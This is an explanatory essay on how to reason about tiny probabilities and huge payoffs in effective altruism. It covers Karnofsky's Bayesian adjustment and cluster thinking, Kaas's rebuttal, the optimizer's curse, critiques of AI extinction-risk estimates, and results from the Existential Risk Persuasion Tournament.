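Karnofsky doesn't think people can usually write down their priors. He would rather state his intuition, admit that it is an intuition and let others challenge it, though he concedes that this can become an excuse for believing what one likes. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Chris Smith, who used to run GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, objects to calling this approach Bayesian. Bayesian methods use a mathematical rule to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Smith says that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation, and that Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking. Smith has a point about the name, but the mathematics still shows what sensible critical thinking should look like if its assumptions hold.

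### Why wilder claims count for less

Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. He assumed that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. The variance of a bell curve is the square of its standard deviation, and a large variance means a wide spread. The best combined estimate is the average of the prior and the new estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

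adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose a person's experience suggests that the value of actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new action is worth 10. If the estimate has a standard error of 1, the prior and the estimate get equal weight and the adjusted value is 5. If the standard error is 10, the estimate gets about a hundredth of the total weight and the adjusted value is about 0.1.

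Karnofsky then considers an estimate of X that is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. Its error is X, so its variance is X²:

adjusted value = (0 ÷ 1 + X ÷ X²) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ X²) = (1 ÷ X) ÷ ((X² + 1) ÷ X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

The adjusted value is highest when X is 1 and falls as the claim gets bigger:

- X = 1: 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5
- X = 10: 10 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.099
- X = 1,000: 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001 ≈ 0.001

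This is Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging. In his view, a mugger who threatens to harm one person deserves more attention than one who threatens to harm a hundred, and one who threatens to harm 3^^^3 people deserves almost none.

The adjustment is much harsher than the discounts people usually apply. Someone trying to be cautious might assume that an estimate of a million has a 99.99% chance of being worthless, and conclude that the action is still worth 100. Under Karnofsky's formula it is worth about 0.000001, which is a hundred million times less.

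The philosopher Toby Ord commented that Karnofsky was treating two questions as one, namely whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. Ord thought the post was a good criticism of raw estimates but not of expected value. Amodei replied that the practical point was more general. He said that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a bad way to pursue it, because the real effects are too hard to compute. He gave the example of promoting the rule of law in a country, which works through small changes in the behaviour of millions of people.

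Another commenter, Jonah S, pointed out that charities may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and that unaided intuition is often insensitive to such differences. He thought it implausible that intuition alone would do better at reducing existential risk than intuition combined with careful calculation. Amodei himself thought calculations could reveal warning signs and inform a decision, but should rarely settle it.

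### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky gave a less mathematical defence in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means breaking a decision into a chain of questions, making a best guess at each and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives and weighing the conclusions they lead to, without letting any uncertain perspective dominate. The perspectives might include an expected value calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. A perspective gets more weight if it is robust, meaning its conclusion would probably not change with further information and thought.

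His example is a choice between Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B, which does research that might help people settle space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to account for doubts. For A, the thinker halves the estimate because the evidence may be overstated and halves it again because of doubts about the organisation. For B, the thinker cuts the estimate successively by 95% because it is speculative, 75% because of doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record.

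These deductions leave a quarter of A's original estimate and 1/8,000 of B's, so B still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's. Estimates about the long-term future easily exceed that ratio. For example, Greaves and MacAskill's main figure for AI safety is 40 trillion times their figure for malaria nets.

A cluster thinker can consider the same facts and choose A. The calculation for B counts only slightly in B's favour because it is so uncertain. The organisation, the experts and the track record all favour A, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident about each. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as good.

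Both kinds of thinker calculate expected values, but a cluster thinker treats the result as one piece of evidence in a qualitative judgement.

Karnofsky accepts that capping the weight of uncertain arguments can look strange, because "Charity A seems like the better organisation" may then count as much as "Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important". He defends the cap partly on the grounds that a long chain of reasoning can easily go wrong. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that would together justify signing up for cryonics, and gave each a probability of 50–80%. Multiplying these gives a total probability between 0.1% and 11%. If one of the ten had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the total would be at most about 1 in 750,000. People are also more likely to overlook a condition that has to hold than to include one that doesn't, so corrections tend to make an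 unusual plan look worse.

He adds that good forecasters combine several models and become suspicious when one model's result differs wildly from the rest. If one part of a forecasting system gave an answer 10 billion times as high as the others, its designers would look for a programming error. Similarly, a drunk person who thinks of a clever argument for jumping off something high should refuse to act on it, however large the benefit seems. Reducing the estimated benefit to allow for drunkenness wouldn't be safe, because the person would have to choose the reduction while drunk.

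These are good reasons for caution, but cluster thinking has no clear rule for counting perspectives. Experts, donors and conventional wisdom may all favor vaccines because vaccines are familiar, in which case they count as one reason, not three. If the space charity really is 200 billion times as important, a cluster thinker who chooses vaccines gives up nearly all the good that either charity could do.

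Karnofsky at first resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including some effective altruists' views about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. They had looked to him like naive chains of logic, but he later decided that people had researched them more thoroughly than he realised. He thinks sequence thinking is better for producing new ideas, explaining them and finding their faults, and that the world needs more of it. But he prefers cluster thinking for the final choice between options.

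### From "I am unsure" to 10⁴⁴ lives

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), Karnofsky tries to express cluster thinking mathematically. He compares a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads with a bet that pays $100 if a little-known business goes public. If his best guess for the business is also 50%, each bet has an expected payout of $50. But he knows that the coin's probability is right, whereas a better-informed person might give a very different probability for the business.

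He treats each perspective as a model with its own estimate and its own uncertainty, which is how far the estimate might move if he improved the model. If the uncertainties follow bell curves and the models' errors are unrelated, he can combine any number of them with the same kind of weighted average:

combined value = (e₁ ÷ u₁² + e₂ ÷ u₂² + …) ÷ (1 ÷ u₁² + 1 ÷ u₂² + …)

Here e is a model's estimate and u is its uncertainty. Suppose Karnofsky's investing record suggests that bets he likes lose $20 on average, with an uncertainty of $20. If the coin estimate of $50 has an uncertainty of $5, the combined value is about $46 and he should take the bet. If the business estimate, also $50, has an uncertainty of $50, the combined value is about −$10 and he should refuse.

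Karnofsky thinks people go wrong when they try to express uncertainty by avoiding small probabilities. Asked whether a donation will save 10⁵⁰ future lives, a person may feel too unsure to give a probability below one in a million. The person then multiplies:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁵⁰ lives = 10⁴⁴ lives

Someone who began by admitting ignorance has ended up certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. The mistake is to treat being unsure of a probability as a reason to say it is at least one in a million. Karnofsky would refuse to bet at a million to one that there is no flying spaghetti monster behind his head, because he dislikes risking large sums for tiny gains. His refusal doesn't mean he thinks there is a one in a million chance of a monster.

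A minimum probability of one in a million also can't be applied consistently, for the reason Thorstad gave. If claims are incompatible with each other, at most a million of them can each be that probable.

Karnofsky rejects the interpretation of his work that people should automatically push uncertain probabilities down towards zero. A model that could easily be wrong by a factor of 10⁴⁰ should hardly change what a person already believes. If they already had good reason to think the donation would help, they can still give.

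The warning applies to Bostrom's 1% credence in a future of 10⁵² lives, which needs some evidence that 1% is closer to the truth than 10⁻²⁰. It applies less strongly to Nanda's 1% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, which doesn't depend on an astronomical payoff.

### The reply on behalf of existential risk charities

Steven Kaas responded to Karnofsky's earlier posts in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). MIRI, which Karnofsky had criticised, funded the reply.

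Kaas begins with an example that supports Karnofsky. A donor is considering a charity that wants to invent "metawidgets". There is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets are impossible and the return is 0, a 50% chance that they are mildly useful and the return is 1, and a 0.01% chance that they are extremely useful and the return is 100. The expected return is:

0.4999 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51

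The modest possibility contributes 50 times as much as the spectacular one. The donor then commissions an analysis that gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. The analysis gives 100.

If the true return is 100, the chance of this result is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. If the true return is 0 or 1, the chance is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The result is therefore four times as likely if the true return is 100, so the ratio of the two contributions moves from 50:1 to 50:4. The expected return rises only from 0.51 to about 0.54, whereas a donor who took the analysis literally would expect 100.

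More evidence could change this. Three independent analyses that each gave 100 would multiply the spectacular possibility's share by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The ratio would become 50:64, and most of the expected value would come from the chance of a spectacular return.

Kaas's main objection is that Karnofsky's bell curve makes extremely high returns so improbable that almost no evidence could establish them. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 10 is less probable than a value of 0 by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The adjusted value can therefore stay close to the mean even when the measurement is excellent. If careful research showed that an action was worth 1,000, with an error of only 100, the formula would give an adjusted value of about 0.1.

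Real charities already differ by more than a bell curve allows. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, points out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. On a bell curve, only one charity in tens of thousands would be more than four standard deviations above the middle, and only one in hundreds of billions more than seven. Shulman also argues that such a prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some charitable work, such as tracking asteroids, must be immensely valuable. A prior that rules out immensely valuable charities therefore implies that humanity is doomed.

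Kaas asks the reader to imagine a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can help to protect, and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to believe in that future after a few dozen heads in a row. Forty heads multiply the odds by about a trillion, so anyone convinced by forty heads must have started with a probability of roughly one in a trillion or more, which is far higher than 10⁻⁵⁰.

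His other objection is that scepticism may be counted twice. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose a low figure for the risk from AI, so a reader who discounts their result because such estimates are usually too high may be correcting for optimism that the low figure already removed.

Kaas also tries to show that AI safety still comes out ahead after a large discount, even if only people now alive count. He cites Anna Salamon's estimate that a dollar of research on AI risk saves eight existing lives in expectation, and compares it with aid that saves a life for $1,000. AI research would then come out behind only if the estimate had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. His argument relies heavily on Salamon's figure, which is the kind of rough estimate in dispute. On Lifland's later figures, AI safety was ahead by only a factor of twelve.

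### How much depends on thin tails

A distribution has thin tails if the probability of extreme values falls very fast, as on a bell curve. Kaas tries a prior with a thicker tail, in which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Under this prior, a hundred times the impact is a thousand times less likely, so evidence ten times as strong is enough to make up the difference. On Karnofsky's bell curve, the probability falls by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹ between 1 and 10 standard deviations from the mean.

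Odds of one in a million are less hopeless than they may sound, because most of the million charities aren't trying to have an enormous effect, and a donor can rule those out at a glance. People also often become confident of things that were initially very unlikely. The chance that a given person in a foreign city is a particular friend from home may be one in billions, but one good look at the friend's face is enough to recognize them.

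The prior's tail can also be too thick. If the probability of an impact falls more slowly than the impact grows, the largest conceivable payoffs dominate even without evidence, and the calculation favours paying the mugger. Karnofsky rejects such priors for this reason. Kaas replies that a probability should come from a model of the world, and that people can't choose one because they like the decisions it leads to.

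Karnofsky's formula gives quite different results if value varies by factors of ten. Suppose most actions are worth between a tenth and ten times as much as a typical one, and the powers of ten follow a bell curve. Someone estimates that a new action is a million times as good as a typical one, but the estimate could easily be a thousand times too high or too low. The weighted average of the powers of ten is 0.6, so the action is probably worth about four times as much as a typical one. Its expected value is about 43 times that of a typical action, because the small chance of a very large value raises the average. If the estimate were a billion and equally uncertain, these figures would rise to about 8 and 86.

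So an estimate of a million still shrinks to a few dozen. But the wilder claim now counts for slightly more than the milder one, whereas the most striking part of Karnofsky's argument was that it would count for less.

Karnofsky maintains that his conclusions don't depend on thin tails. In his view, a sufficiently vague estimate hardly changes a moderately informative prior, whatever the exact shapes of the two distributions. But in a note added to his 2014 model, he explained that it uses medians, the middle values, because very thick tails produced unrealistically high averages. He believed the same points would hold for averages, but hadn't done the work to show it. This gap is important because an expected value is an average, and a small chance of an enormous payoff can raise the average without affecting the median.

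### Karnofsky's answer and the common ground

Karnofsky answered Kaas that his prior had always been about how good one action is compared with the others available, according to a better-informed version of his own reasoning, not about how many lives an action might save. He thinks the same way about amateur investors. Several of their hundred investments may bring enormous gains, yet he would expect each one to lose money on average. Similarly, a few actions may turn out to have enormous effects even if nobody can identify in advance an action with an enormous expected value.

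He also suspected that people underrate ordinary charity. Suppose one action has a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one person. The person saved will affect others, and through them may have some tiny chance of affecting the whole future. If so, the gap between the two actions is much smaller than it looks.

Kaas had tried to estimate one such effect. He assumed that aid saves a life for $1,000, that saving lives speeds up economic growth, and that humanity therefore settles space slightly sooner. On his rough figures, $1 billion of aid does as much good this way as reducing the risk of extinction by about one in a few trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for the same money spent on AI safety is millions of times as large. Aid might also make humanity safer, but Kaas thought it would be quite a coincidence if buying malaria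 nets were the best way to do that.

Kaas and Karnofsky agreed on more than the title of Kaas's post suggests. Both held that a vast possible payoff neither rules out a charity nor shows that it is a good one. They thought an existential risk charity deserves support if it can make a strong case that it is likely to have an effect, and that arguing "even a tiny chance would be worth it" is not enough. Karnofsky said he had never believed that his adjustment refuted the case for existential risk charity in general. He and Kaas probably disagreed about how strong a charity's case has to be, and about whether MIRI's was strong enough.

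In 2014 Karnofsky explained how a long shot could pass his test. A donor may not know the exact chance of success but may be confident that it is at least high enough to justify the money. He also endorsed a rule of taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, which supports work on global catastrophes without any precise estimate. MIRI asked him to add that it considered the risk it worked on to have a high probability.

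### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. For example, an analyst might compare three projects that are all worth exactly 0, using estimates that are too high as often as they are too low, with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. With 30 projects, the average overestimate rises to about 2, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

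The curse is that people expect too much from the option they select, but that option may still be the best one, as the statistician Andrew Gelman emphasises in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The disappointment also shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction confirmed this, though it changed some of their original figures.

The optimizer's curse can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A health project has an estimated value of 1 with an error of 0.5, and an AI safety project has an estimated value of 3 with an error of 3. After Karnofsky's adjustment, the health project is worth 0.8 and the AI project 0.3. Someone who picks the highest raw estimate from a long list of causes will therefore tend to pick a poorly understood one. But if two AI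 safety projects have equally rough estimates and the same prior, the adjustment doesn't change which is better.

Smith and Winkler, like Karnofsky, recommend combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. This works well for an organisation with a long record of predictions and measured results. Chris Smith thinks it is usually unworkable for effective altruists, who rarely have such a record and often support causes that nobody has tried before. He suggests looking for options that seem good on several models and funding work whose results people can observe.

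Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the curse. In Smith's example, a donor feels that a problem is very big, and that a certain group would cost little to fund and has a small chance of solving it. The donor compares this impression with impressions of other groups and supports the group that seems best. The impressions contain errors, and the donor is still selecting the most favourable one.

Informal judgement may limit the damage from errors. A calculation can be wrong by a factor of a trillion because somebody entered the wrong exponent, whereas few people can feel a trillion times as enthusiastic about one charity as another. People's scepticism about claims that sound too good to be true also works as a rough prior. But their insensitivity to scale also makes them miss real differences, such as those of several hundredfold that Shulman found between vaccination and typical charity in rich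 countries.

Jonah S mentioned a study of jam ratings in which people who had to give reasons agreed less with professional tasters than people who simply gave a rating. This is some evidence that spelling out one's reasoning can make a judgement worse. But the finding may not apply to existential risk, because people have eaten jam all their lives and know at once whether they like it, while nobody has comparable experience of preventing extinction.

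Calculation also makes the disappointment easier to detect. A funder who predicted that a grant would save 1,000 lives can compare that figure with the result and, if the grant saved fewer, trust the next prediction less. A judgement that the grant was "very promising" is harder to check, because a funder can interpret nearly any result as consistent with it. This advantage is smaller for existential risk, where a funder can check only intermediate steps.

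GiveWell uses both methods against the curse. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* responds to critics who wanted GiveWell to model uncertainty more explicitly. GiveWell says it already reduces many key figures in its models instead of taking the data at face value, though it hasn't always done so consistently. It plans to test more often how much its results depend on particular assumptions. It also continues to use cluster thinking, because it considers expert opinion a good guide to arguments it hasn't thought of.

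## The view that the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Karnofsky corrects rough estimates, so he needs an estimate to start from. Other critics think nobody has one good enough to start from, at least for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, because the people who supply them can't justify them to skeptics.

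### Frequencies, theories and track records

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to past frequencies, a theory or a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three are missing for AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, but that is accurate enough for insurance. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction from AI, but we can't learn from any of these how likely people are to build a superintelligent machine, or to lose control of it.

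A good theory can make up for a lack of observed frequencies. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect that night. Holmes can be this precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and he is unsure only about which bust contains it. Asteroid researchers are in a fairly similar position. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

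Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain. That assumption is much less certain, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI. Others, such as Joseph Carlsmith, break the risk into steps, but they still have to judge the probability of each step.

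The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. Suppose someone who is excellent at predicting elections announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is no sign of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions is likewise no reason to trust a forecast of extinction from AI.

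They add that even a long record would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it, while G never gives a figure below 1%. G will therefore give 1% to an event with a one in a million chance, which is 10,000 times too high. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, G's expected score on each of those rare events is worse than F's by no more than about 0.01. Averaged over all events, the gap is less than 0.0001, and luck causes much bigger differences. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of F outscoring G, or around a trillion under the Brier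 score, which uses squared errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such exaggeration from the evidence. This is too strong, because an examiner could look at G's low forecasts separately. If G gives 1% to 300 events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. It would be harder to find 300 events that resemble extinction from AI closely enough for the test to be relevant.

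They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of plausible estimates does better by reporting a figure near the top of that range.

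Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The middle value is 0.1%, but the average is 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value is closer to what we ordinarily mean by a person's true belief. But expected value calculations need the average. With eight billion lives at stake, the three possibilities imply 800 million, 8 million and 80,000 expected deaths, which average about 270 million, or 3.4% of eight billion, so a forecaster who reports 3.4% isn't exaggerating. However, nearly all of that figure comes from the 1 in 10 possibility, so it is only as well founded as the forecaster's reasons for giving that possibility a one-in-three chance.

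### What happened when forecasters compared notes

The most thorough attempt to forecast existential risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers knew it would be difficult. That March, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were a poor fit for the subject, because forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right and have few short-term signs to go by.

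Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. The other 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They gave probabilities, wrote out their reasons, argued with each other and revised their figures, and they could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it give these median estimates:

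| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully revising their beliefs based on evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, as people may do when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about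 the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

Some participants had a more mundane explanation for the failure to agree. One spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for a response, and by then had forgotten the reasoning. Another thought the subject was too complicated to argue about in comment threads, where people reply at different times, and wished the teams had held calls. The failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence that agreement is impossible than it first appears.

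It is also unclear how well the experts represented their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion about who chooses to make such forecasts. They don't show that the worried experts were wrong, since people may join a movement concerned with existential risk because they have studied the evidence.

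By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Experts did better on AI, though both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

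By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. One reason is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen.

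Narayanan and Kapoor had said that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because people trained in forecasting usually beat subject experts. The results on AI make that advice doubtful, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Someone could correctly foresee how fast AI would improve and still be wrong about whether people would keep control of it. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so nobody can yet use the record to decide whom to believe. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

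An experiment on how the question is asked is more troubling. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Either the odds format or the examples could have caused the drop.

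An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be large. If the wording changed experts' answers by even a factor of a thousand, their 3% for AI could have been 1 in 33,000. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on experts to measure the effect on them.

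### Methods for producing the figures

Forecasters' opinions are only one source of probabilities. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 66 sources in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020) and found that 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI.

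They rated each method on how well it uses the evidence (rigour), how well it deals with uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply it (accessibility) and how useful the results are for policy. Six of their ten ratings are:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation from past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
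| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of the events that could lead to a disaster, with probabilities for how each depends on the others. Researchers mostly use worse methods because the better ones take more time and expertise.

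Having data and a model doesn't guarantee agreement. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, and separately Ron Fouchier, estimated the chance that experiments on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. They used the same simple model, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. They disagreed more than people estimating AI risk do, even though they had records of laboratory infections to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, present the unreliability of AI estimates as a special problem.

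Survey results can also depend on how the experts' answers are combined. For example, three experts might put the chance that superintelligence arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of extinction if it does at 10%, 1% and 20% respectively. Their overall estimates are then 9%, 0.5% and 2%, with a median of 2%. A researcher who instead takes the median answer to each question and multiplies them gets 50% × 10% = 5%, which is more than twice as high, though neither calculation contains a mistake.

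Beard and colleagues recommend more structured questioning, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. They describe how David Manheim asked specialists whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. Many at first said no. Manheim then asked what would make it impossible and what such a disease would have to be like. All but one came to accept that it was possible, and the one who still disagreed could now explain that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

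The 2022 tournament, a structured exercise of roughly this kind, produced a detailed record of people's reasons but no agreement. That is still an improvement on a bare number, because readers can judge the reasons for themselves. Beard and colleagues want researchers to state their methods and uncertainty, and to stop repeating weak estimates when better ones exist. They still want researchers to quantify the risks, because they think this is necessary for setting priorities and weighing one risk against another.

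### Disaster research and democratic judgement

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) accept that expected value is a useful theoretical tool, but they think people who study existential risk apply it where it works worst, with tiny probabilities and very little information. They also object that the resulting number conceals a moral judgement about what the future is worth. As an example of a figure that looks more scientific than it is, they cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Ord's estimate covers extinction as well as outcomes such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

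Cremer and Kemp would rather borrow from disaster research, where analysts look beyond the hazard itself. A flood does more damage if many people live near the river (exposure), if their houses are weak (vulnerability) or if the authorities handle it badly (response). They apply this to a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war or a large eruption stopped the spraying for a long time, temperatures would rise very quickly, adding to the harm from the original disaster. An analyst who considers war, volcanoes and climate one at a time would miss this.

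The approach also lets researchers consider more remedies, including not building a dangerous technology at all. But it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. Cremer and Kemp want to ask how much something raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world, rather than whether it is an existential risk. This is a better question but harder to answer. They also suggest a simple threshold or test of plausibility to keep researchers from wasting effort on far-fetched dangers. Somebody would have to choose where to set it, as with Borel's and Monton's thresholds.

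Researchers can do some useful work without any figures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces routes from an initial failure, through its spread and failed attempts to stop it, to a disaster from which humanity can't recover, but doesn't estimate the probability of extinction. If every version of a route includes a certain step, blocking that step reduces the risk from that route, however large the risk was. A safety team can find worthwhile safeguards this way, though it will need at least rough probabilities to choose between two if it can afford only one.

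Cremer and Kemp's boldest proposal is that ordinary citizens should help decide which risks humanity takes. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a uniform group whose members are individually better. They also regard democracy as a safeguard, because governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them, and could use fear of human extinction to justify almost anything. They think a diverse assembly of citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a vast future.

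The forecasting research gives this proposal mixed support. The median of the tournament forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. The survey respondents whose answers fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million were also members of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that combining forecasts does little good if everyone shares the same bias.

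Citizens have a stronger claim to decide how much danger is acceptable, and for what purpose. The people who would bear a risk can reasonably demand a say in whether to take it, even if they are bad at estimating it. They would still need someone to tell them roughly how large the risk is.

### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Some philosophers and effective altruists doubt that a single probability could be right when the evidence is this thin. They think a person's credence can be imprecise, covering a range such as 1–20% in which no figure is better supported than the others. On the usual version of this view, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every figure in the range.

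Suppose a research programme has between a 1 and a 5 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and between a 0.5 and a 3 in a million chance of causing one. Its net effect could be anything from a 2 in a million increase in the chance of catastrophe to a 4.5 in a million reduction. Someone with these credences can't call the programme good, bad or a tie. In a tie, any small extra benefit would decide the matter, but an extra benefit of 0.1 in a million only shifts the range to between a 1.9 in a million increase and a 4.6 in a million reduction, which still includes both harm and benefit.

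In 2025 the debate turned to the argument that such ranges should be very wide because people are unaware of many of the outcomes that matter. Nobody can put a sensible probability on a possibility they have never imagined. People who try to improve the far future also keep discovering considerations that reverse their view of a plan, such as the worry that AI safety work speeds up the development of dangerous systems. If those still undiscovered are just as important, many expected values are defensible today and no single one is justified. This problem differs from Wilkinson's fear that the future has no expected value at all.

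One reply is that unknown considerations are as likely to favour a plan as to count against it, so they cancel out. But each new discovery moves the assessment one way or the other, and opposing reasons that nobody can weigh against each other are different from reasons that balance. Another reply is to extrapolate from the known considerations, which works only if they are representative of the unknown ones.

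A third reply is that an altruist in 1800 who promoted peace, reflection and good institutions would have done well by today's standards, despite knowing nothing about nuclear weapons or computers. This is some evidence that such strategies work even when unforeseen things happen. But it is weak evidence about the far future, because the last two centuries depended on familiar human and economic forces, while the next million years might depend on what superintelligent machines do in space.

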